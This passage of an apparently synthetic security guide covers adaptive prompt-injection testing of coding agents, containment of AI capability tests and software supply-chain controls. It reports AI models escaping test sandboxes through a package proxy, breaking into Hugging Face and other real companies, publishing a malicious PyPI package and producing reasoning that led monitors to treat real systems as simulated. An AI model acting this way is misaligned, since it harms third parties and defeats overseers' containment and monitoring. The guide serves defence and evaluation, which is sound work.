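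The model in those tests is now two years old, but the gap between fixed and tailored attacks has appeared repeatedly since. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero in the original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections, performed better than the other filters but still let through 71% of attacks.

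On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also warn against relying on a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because the attack can fool the judge too. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

These results show what a determined attacker can achieve with ample computing power and, in some cases, feedback such as a filter's confidence score. The percentages aren't comparable between defences because the tests differed. Some defences also target users who try to misuse a chatbot rather than prompt injection. All 12 relied on prompts, training or detectors, so the study gives no success rate for attacks on an access token with narrow permissions or a firewall.

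Later work with weaker attackers found smaller gaps between results on fixed and adaptive attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave an automated attacker six rounds of revision and told it only whether each attempt had worked. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally did better. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had looked strong on fixed attacks, though the test used only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

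Ma and colleagues also found that, with PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified the whole action and in 54% where the action depended on what the agent read. "Fix this issue" is a request of the second kind, because the agent has to work out what to do from a stranger's text. Testing the coding agent only on fully specified commands would understate its exposure.

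*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive, automated attacker to test nine configurations meant to keep secrets out of a model's replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only type that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test was narrow, because the filter only had to inspect replies, and an agent can also leak a secret through a tool call.

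Models have become more resistant to attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually find it harder. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team choosing a fixed set of test attacks should therefore prefer those that have succeeded against robust models.

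By autumn 2026, the best models had almost stopped falling for the attacks collected in such competitions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents and tried it on 100 scenarios. With 150 queries allowed per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in 87 when Gemini 4 Argon ran it. When the attacker could use up to 320 queries, that fell to 66. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the target actions were harmless, so the figures show how often the model follows an attacker's instructions, not how often customers would be harmed.

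In adaptive testing, the example company gives the attackers a full description of its defences, including the harness rules. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for human testers, and the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who knows the policy. Few companies can stage a public competition, but a small team can test with a strong current model and a few people who know the product. The test report should state who or what attacked, how many attempts they had and what they knew, because a success rate means little without those facts.

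### What a clean test run proves

If the coding agent completes 300 runs with planted instructions and produces no forbidden outcome, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure per run is about 1%. This assumes the runs are independent, so that an agent with a chance *p* of failing on each run has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of 300 clean runs. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For any large number of clean runs *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

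An attacker may try many times, so even a low failure rate can leave an agent vulnerable. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
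| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be far lower or even zero. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the weakness, it needs new tests, because it made the fix with the original 300 in view and passing them again would not be fresh evidence.

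The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same throughout, that the testers notice every failure, and that the runs are independent. The last assumption is often wrong. If the 300 runs consist of 30 issues repeated ten times, and every repeat of an issue has the same outcome, the team has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%.

An attacker's repeated attempts are not independent either. If every try in CAISI's repeated tests had had the same 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost certainly have produced a success on each of the five tasks. The actual average success rate after 25 tries was 80%, so attacks on some tasks must have failed nearly every time. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can also do better than independent attempts would suggest. When Kurakin and colleagues let their strongest attacker carry lessons from one scenario to the next, Gemini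 3.8 Flash resisted in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the attacker started each scenario without those lessons.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect record against the weaker attackers, and a hundred scenarios without a breach give an upper bound of about 3% on the breach rate. But the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within the same query limit and 34% with its full budget. The bound was correct only for the weaker attackers, and thousands more runs against them would have made it look more precise without showing how the agent would perform against the stronger one.

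### Release thresholds

The company should set its thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved. The numbers below are only examples.

| Measure | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcomes that take effect, fixed attacks | None in 300 different issues |
| Forbidden outcomes that take effect, adaptive attacks | None within the agreed number of attempts |
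| Forbidden actions that the agent attempts, adaptive attacks | At most 5% of scenarios |
| Ordinary issues solved | At least 95% of the number solved without the added controls |
| Requests for a person's approval | At most one in ten issues |

The release can therefore go ahead even if some planted instructions fool the model, provided that something outside the model stops every resulting action. This standard is sensible for a public tracker, where a stranger can easily post a hundred issues. No practical number of clean test runs would show that the model alone can withstand that many attempts. If only a few known customers could post, attempts would be fewer and easier to trace, and the company could accept a weaker guarantee.

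The last two measures are needed because an agent that refuses every task would pass all the others. Ma and colleagues found that the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tested. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan derived from the user's request, reduced completion from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Two other defences that restrict actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most seven percentage points with GPT-4o-mini. A threshold based only on attack success would hide these differences, and developers whose agent has become much less useful may well go back to one without controls.

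Testers also need the comparison with an undefended agent to judge what a defence contributes. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so the vendor of any product added to that agent could have claimed an attack success rate near zero. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* compares the agent's usefulness with and without the defence, and counts approval requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose further measures, including an unsafe action rate and the time needed to contain an incident.

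### Changes that force a retest

Only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed deal mainly with whether test evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on the agent's behaviour. They identify three common ways for evidence to go out of date: changes in memory or retrieved material, changes in tools, and changes in the environment or workload. Their advice is to decide beforehand which changes cancel a result and how much testing each one requires. The coding agent's list might be:

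| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model, harness or system prompt | Everything |
| New tool, or wider permissions on a token | Component tests of its limits, all tests of the assembled agent, adaptive attacks |
| New version of the skill or MCP server | Component tests, plus every task that uses it |
| Issues from a new group of people | Planted instructions, adaptive attacks and a review of the thresholds |
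| A stronger attacking model becomes available | Adaptive attacks |
| No known change for a month | A small fixed set of tasks and attacks |

The company does the monthly run because it accesses its model through a provider, which may change the model without telling the company. A sudden shift in the results would be a reason to repeat the full tests.

Test results can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed, because attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios when an attacker of its own generation had 150 queries for each, but 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon with the same number of queries. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, has held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The example company could likewise schedule new adaptive attacks whenever a stronger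 model comes out.

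## Containing the tests themselves

Stronger attacking models also make the tests more dangerous to run. In its adaptive tests, the example company tells a capable model to get past the coding agent's defences, and a model that works on this for hours may also find a way out of the test environment. Companies that develop models run a larger risk because they switch off a model's production safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests and replies for prohibited activity, to measure how much it could do in a cyber attack. They can't measure its skill if it refuses the task, but the test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards.

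In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The Australian guidance as a procedure

In November, ASD published advice for such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests of cyber ability and tests of agents intended for cyber defence, if the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or if testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover production systems, which the joint guidance from May addresses. ASD uses "testing harness" to mean all the controls, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around a test, which is much broader than the agent's own harness.

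The example company is testing a coding agent for ordinary work, so its tests fall outside the formal scope. But its adaptive tests give an attacking model a goal and a shell, so the same steps apply.

1. Model the threats. Testers write down how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. The company can reuse its four attack paths, this time with the agent under test as the attacker.
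2. Limit permissions. The test agent gets access only to the test copies of the company's systems, and its credentials don't work in production.
3. Issue short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The company could give each run its own dummy token, which expires when the run ends. The token's log then also shows which run used it.
4. Monitor the run, with a person overseeing it.
5. Rehearse the shutdown. Operators must be able to isolate systems or stop the test, and ASD wants them to try the procedure before they need it. The company can time how long it takes from the first alert until the last process has stopped.
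6. Fix the weaknesses that the test exposed, and change the next test accordingly.

ASD also cautions against relying only on prompts or safeguards built into the model. Its guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests. This makes sense because someone has to decide in advance that an expensive test may be stopped halfway. Canada's national AI safety institute has also published containment guidance. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk.

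### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The models worked in isolated containers with no direct internet access. To limit their access, OpenAI had them install software through a package proxy, its own installation of Artifactory. The models reached the internet through a flaw in this proxy. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

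OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the proxy, and instances of forbidden internet access | It reports no containment step |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
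| 5 July | After the proxy failed, responders found that agents had administrator control of it | Took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt proxy came online | Blocked the known flaw, withdrew a credential that many workloads had shared, and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
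| 19 July | A tool raised an alert about unusual activity under the proxy's cloud identities | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Blocked ExploitGym completely and cut research workloads' outbound access |
| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the research model's family and locked its weights, then stopped all related training and use |

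Responders connected the alert of 27 June to the right test and saw that agents were using the proxy to reach other parts of the network, but nobody stopped the run. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. The people on call needed a rule that finding an agent outside its permitted area is reason enough to stop a test. Better monitoring tools alone would not have fixed the problem.

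On 6 July OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about but not the basic weakness, which was that agents in the sandbox could still contact a complicated server with its own route to the internet. They escaped again within two days. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for the fixed version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities, so closing one of them was unlikely to be enough.

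During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own credential store. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

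#### What held at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring had found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security signals from everyday noise. The monitoring did not prevent serious damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents got in partly by using valid credentials that users had exposed online.

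Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no bulk extraction from its databases and no writes to them from the machines it examined. He warns that clean published packages don't prove that the intruder lacked write access. His caution was justified, because an agent did change a private repository and open a draft proposal to merge the change. Someone closed the proposal, and nothing reached a release.

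Some permission limits held as well. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and could read information about it, but the system refused its requests for the cluster's wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents reached such secrets by other routes, so the limit didn't protect the cluster.

Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, because the intruders had spread during a weekend. When its investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the malicious material, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When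 the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other teams to try their investigation tools on real malicious files before an incident.

The SANS article, written before OpenAI's full report, also recommends treating OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborates it. Hugging Face, the victim, has since provided some corroboration. Its investigators had independently found the address of OpenAI's proxy.

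#### Changes to the network and supporting services

OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the service that runs its research containers. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed any direct or indirect route to the internet, except through a service that supplies cached content for particular workflows. Separate controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce this, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host more strongly than containers do.

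OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact. This change addresses the cause of the incident most directly. On 9 July, a firewall blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then went through the proxy. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the new design regularly, but it has published no results, so the design is plausible but unproven.

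### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

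An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments for these models. A misunderstanding between the two companies left an open path to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out, and neither company noticed the path until the review. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

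In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials. PyPI's automatic checks eventually removed the package, but no control in the test environment had stopped the upload. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

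Breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If the runs had been independent, a trial of 3,000 would have had about an 88% chance of showing no breach. A trial without breaches would therefore have been poor evidence that the environment was sealed. A single attempt to open an outside address from inside the environment could have revealed the open path.

The first review also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. The breach happened in January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cyber tests, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude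 review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but didn't change its actions much until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

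A correct prompt could thus have helped in some of these runs, but it would have been a weak barrier for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Tests of that kind can't use a sealed network, so they depend much more on monitoring.

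### What production safeguards might have stopped

Both companies have retrospectively estimated how the safeguards missing from these tests would have performed, and both were assessing their own products.

| Company | Safeguard | The company's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers for dangerous cyber requests | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe |
| OpenAI | Production harness and system prompt | Can reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of its level in the tests |
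| OpenAI | A second model that reviews risky tool calls | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Anthropic | Cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked the first three incidents |
| Anthropic | Classifiers in the automatic mode of products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of those three |

OpenAI describes its figures for the harness and the reviewing model as preliminary. Anthropic's July statement was broader than its later results. It said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, without mentioning any that would miss a case. Both companies also knew what they were looking for, and a safeguard that catches a known incident may still miss the next one or raise so many false alarms that staff ignore it.

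The classifiers that each company lists first are also of little use for containing a capability test, because they would block the exploit work the test is meant to measure. Monitors that look for an agent leaving its permitted area can stay on. Anthropic now runs one that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

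A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, though. Anthropic tried new monitors that read transcripts after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A simple rule that raises an alarm when a sandbox contacts any outside address would not have depended on the model's beliefs or its stated reasoning.

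METR may provide a more impartial view. It and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, assessed the models' behaviour in the OpenAI case and plan to publish their own report. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

### A checklist before each run

The failures at OpenAI and the rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow suggest six checks. Anthropic doesn't apply those rules to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. The example company could likewise use fewer checks for ordinary practice issues and all six whenever it has a strong model carry out attacks.

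1. Probe every network path from inside the sandbox. The tester tries an outside address directly, then through each service that the sandbox can contact. Blocking web traffic is not enough, as SANS Internet Storm Center points out with an earlier weakness in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked web requests but still allowed the name lookups that computers use to find addresses. Those were enough to carry data out. Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to search for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.

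2. Supply packages without a live route outward. Before the run, the company copies the packages that the task needs onto a server that cannot fetch anything else. The sandbox should have read access only, since OpenAI's agents used their proxy to pass messages and share credentials between runs. The price is that some tasks will fail for want of a package, so the testers should first complete one run themselves with the same set.

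3. Confirm that the task has a solution within its limits. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time has a reason to look elsewhere. For the coding agent, a developer can check that the bug in each trial issue is fixable with the files provided.

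4. State the scope in the prompt. It should name the permitted targets, actions and network limits, and phrase them as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, the agent has been given a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The tests on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 suggest that this check is cheap and worth doing, and that nobody should count on it.

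5. Watch the logs live. The monitor needs to know the scope, cover the network as well as the agent's reasoning and actions, and be able to end the run. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so even a person who looked in every few hours might have cut the harm short. The company should keep these logs on a system that the agent can't reach.

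6. Name who may stop the run. This person needs the authority to stop it on suspicion, and a deputy for nights and weekends. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a page. For the example company, a mistaken stop would cost some computing time and a repeated test, so the named person should stop the run first and investigate afterwards.

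## Controlling packages, models and plugins from download to production

A company that downloads packages directly from a public registry relies on the registry to catch malicious ones in time. PyPI was too slow to catch one that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test. A package proxy lets the company hold files, examine them and reject them itself.

The security vendor Bloom Security found that AI agents at dozens of organisations install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's machine, not counting their dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). At ten minutes each, reviewing 350 packages would take a person 58 hours a month. Bloom has a commercial interest in high figures, but even 35 packages a month would be too many to review carefully alongside other work. Software therefore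 has to do most of the checking, and people should decide only the doubtful cases.

### The route from request to load

Suppose the coding agent is fixing an issue and needs a library for reading dates. The company also wants to run OpenAI's Privacy Filter on each issue before the agent reads it. This model, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, finds and removes personal details in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Unlike the agent's main model, Privacy Filter is a set of files that the company downloads and runs itself.

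1. Request. The agent or a developer names the artifact and the exact version. The proxy looks for it on the approved list. If the name is new, a person confirms that it belongs to the intended project, starting from the project's own website. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers can register those names in advance, as Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, warns. For Privacy Filter, the person confirms that the repository belongs to OpenAI. If the name is wrong, the proxy refuses the request, and the agent does without the library or hands the task back.

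2. Package proxy. The proxy fetches the file once, computes its digest and compares it with the digest that the project or registry publishes. If they differ, it discards the file and alerts the security team. The part that fetches files should be separate from the part that serves them to agents, which needs no route to the internet. The proxy that OpenAI's agents escaped through in July had such a route.

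3. Quarantine. The file stays where nobody can install it until the waiting period ends. The proxy then asks the registry whether the version is still available with the same digest. If the registry has withdrawn or changed it, the proxy rejects its own copy.

4. Checks. Software verifies the signature and the provenance attestation, then scans for malware and known flaws. For the model, it also checks the file format and rejects any scripts in the folder. A file that fails stays in quarantine until the security team has looked at it. Many honest projects publish no signature or attestation, so the company has to decide beforehand when a missing one counts as a failure.

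5. Approval. A new version of a familiar library can go through automatically if it passes every check. The owner named in the inventory decides on new libraries, new publishers and all models. The proxy records a refusal against the digest, so that a second request for the same file doesn't reach a more lenient colleague.

6. Staging. The team installs the library in a closed sandbox with a dummy token, runs the project's tests and logs every attempted connection. It runs Privacy Filter on old issues and counts the personal details it misses. An unexplained connection or a poor result sends the artifact back to its owner.

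7. Promotion. The team adds the artifact's digest to the release manifest, a signed list of everything in one version of the agent. It then copies the tested files to the production store, without downloading or building them again. If a digest differs from the one in staging, promotion stops.

8. Load. A launcher that the agent can't modify recomputes the digests just before the agent starts. If one is wrong, the new version doesn't start and the previous one stays in service.

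The date library can't complete this route while the agent waits, so for ordinary work the agent has to use versions the company has already approved. The company should count the tasks that fail as a result, because developers who lose too much work this way will try to bypass the proxy.

A proxy for Python and JavaScript packages leaves other download routes open. Coding agents fetch plugins from code repositories, editors fetch extensions from marketplaces, and model loaders download weights on first use. Each of these routes needs to go through the proxy or be blocked by a firewall rule.

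### Four questions about a file

The checks in step 4 are easy to confuse because a tool may report them all as "verified". They answer different questions.

| Question | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same file? | Digest | Whether the original was sound |
| Who signed it? | Signature | Whether the signer is trustworthy and still controls the key |
| How was it built? | Provenance attestation | Whether the source code and build instructions were sound |
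| Is it harmless? | No direct proof, only reviews, scans and trials | Anything the reviewers overlooked or the trials didn't trigger |

The digest function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. It is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same digest. But a matching digest is useful only if the reference value came from somewhere the attacker couldn't change and a program computes the digest of the file that is about to run.

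#### Pins that nobody verified

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes four coding agents that skipped this computation. Plugin marketplaces can pin a plugin to one commit, a snapshot of its source code with a unique 40-character identifier. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to hold, so reviewing and pinning a plugin gave a company no protection against this substitution.

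Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without any action by the user. A marketplace can't fully fix the flaw because the agent resolves the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|
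| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it for most users and will not patch it |

AIR's technical finding is credible, even though AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter and advertises in the same article that customers of both were unaffected. The Codex changelog lists a change to verify plugin checkouts, and AIR reports that Anthropic confirmed its own fix. But the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the flaw, and none of the four vendors had issued an advisory by 18 September. A team that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have seen no reason to install 2.1.179.

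The safest response is for the company to verify plugins itself instead of relying on the agent's check. It can copy a reviewed plugin into its own proxy, record a digest of the whole folder, and have the launcher compare the installed folder with that digest. This would also work if another agent had a similar flaw.

KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, added by GitHub in November, that lets administrators allow skills, hooks, MCP servers and extensions into Copilot only through plugins. One route is easier to supervise than several. But with the setting on, the company would rely more heavily on plugin pins, so it should first confirm that its version of Copilot verifies them.

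#### A marketplace copy that differed from its source

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used a stolen credential to place the copy directly on the marketplace's cache. The copy was never on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later.

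Comparing the cached file with the one on Open VSX would have exposed the change. A signature made with Anthropic's key would have exposed it too, if the editor checked for one. A digest stored in the same cache might not have helped, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too.

After an earlier incident, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scans of extensions at publication. Such checks at the source could not catch the tampered copy because it entered downstream of them. Cursor's own application was safe because the company ships it from a separate system, which the attacker never reached.

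The case also favours lists of approved files over lists of bad ones. Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, named version 2.1.313 and gave digests of the tampered files for Mac and Windows. Two weeks later, Cursor named 2.1.312 as well. In the meantime, a company that blocked only the published digests could have kept using a tampered 2.1.312. Allowing only digests the company had approved would have blocked both versions.

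#### The right signature from the wrong publisher

The signer computes a file's digest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key signed exactly that file. The verifier still needs to know whose key it is and whether that party is the right one to sign the file.

A model is usually a folder of files, with the weights often split into several parts. The publisher should sign a list of digests for every file in the folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a tool that works this way. A signature over the whole list lets the company detect missing or added files as well as altered ones. If the signature covers only the weights, someone can replace the configuration unnoticed.

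Registries can also establish who published a package without a long-lived password. Under npm's Trusted Publishing, a project names a GitHub repository, and the registry accepts new versions built there. Bloom found that the registry identified the repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, so an outsider who took over the name could have published a version that the registry attributed to the real project. Adebayo reports that this left more than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, open to attackers who hadn't stolen any credentials. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

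Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of these packages. This shows that agents do install packages exposed to the flaw, but not that anyone had attacked that package. To protect itself, the example company can record the publisher's permanent ID where the registry provides one. It should also have a person review any change of owner, repository or build workflow as if the package were new.

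HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported on 7 May that an account called Open-OSS had published a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added a script that installed malware on Windows machines. The attacker didn't need a flaw in any registry, and if Open-OSS had signed its files, the signatures would have been valid.

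The fake's popularity made it look safer than it was. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. According to Glitchwire, HiddenLayer suspects that the attackers inflated the download and like counts, so the number of victims is unknown. The example company would have avoided the fake in step 1 by following the link from OpenAI's own site. Otherwise, its proxy would have blocked the fake in step 4, because it rejects scripts in model folders.

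#### Valid provenance on malicious packages

A provenance attestation is a signed record from a build service that identifies the service and the repository, commit and workflow it used to produce a file. Checking for one is a good way to catch a harmful package that an attacker built on a private machine and uploaded with a stolen password, because that package will lack an attestation from the project's usual workflow.

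Provenance checking fails when the attacker gets into the build workflow. In 2026, the Shai-Hulud campaigns, a series of attacks using self-spreading malware, included malicious npm packages with valid provenance attestations. Such an attestation can be entirely accurate, because if someone changes the source code or the build instructions, the usual service builds the harmful version and signs a correct record of that build.

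The company can still check an attestation's details as well as its validity. Its policy should specify the expected repository, workflow and branch, and reject a valid attestation that lists different ones. The company can also look up the commit and check whether anyone reviewed it. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, about a member of the same malware family called Miasma, describes an unsigned commit that looked like an automatic dependency update. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories. A project that accepted only signed and reviewed commits might have stopped the change before any build began.

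Companies often exempt their own packages from such checks, which is risky. Trent describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September. A coding assistant in a hijacked session recommended a poisoned PyPI package, and the attacker then used Shai-Hulud to spread through about 100 internal repositories and poison a package under the victim's name. That package caused a second infection. The example company should therefore put internal packages through the same signature checks, trials and manifest as public ones, though it can shorten the wait when its own developers have reviewed the change.

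### Files that run code on loading or opening

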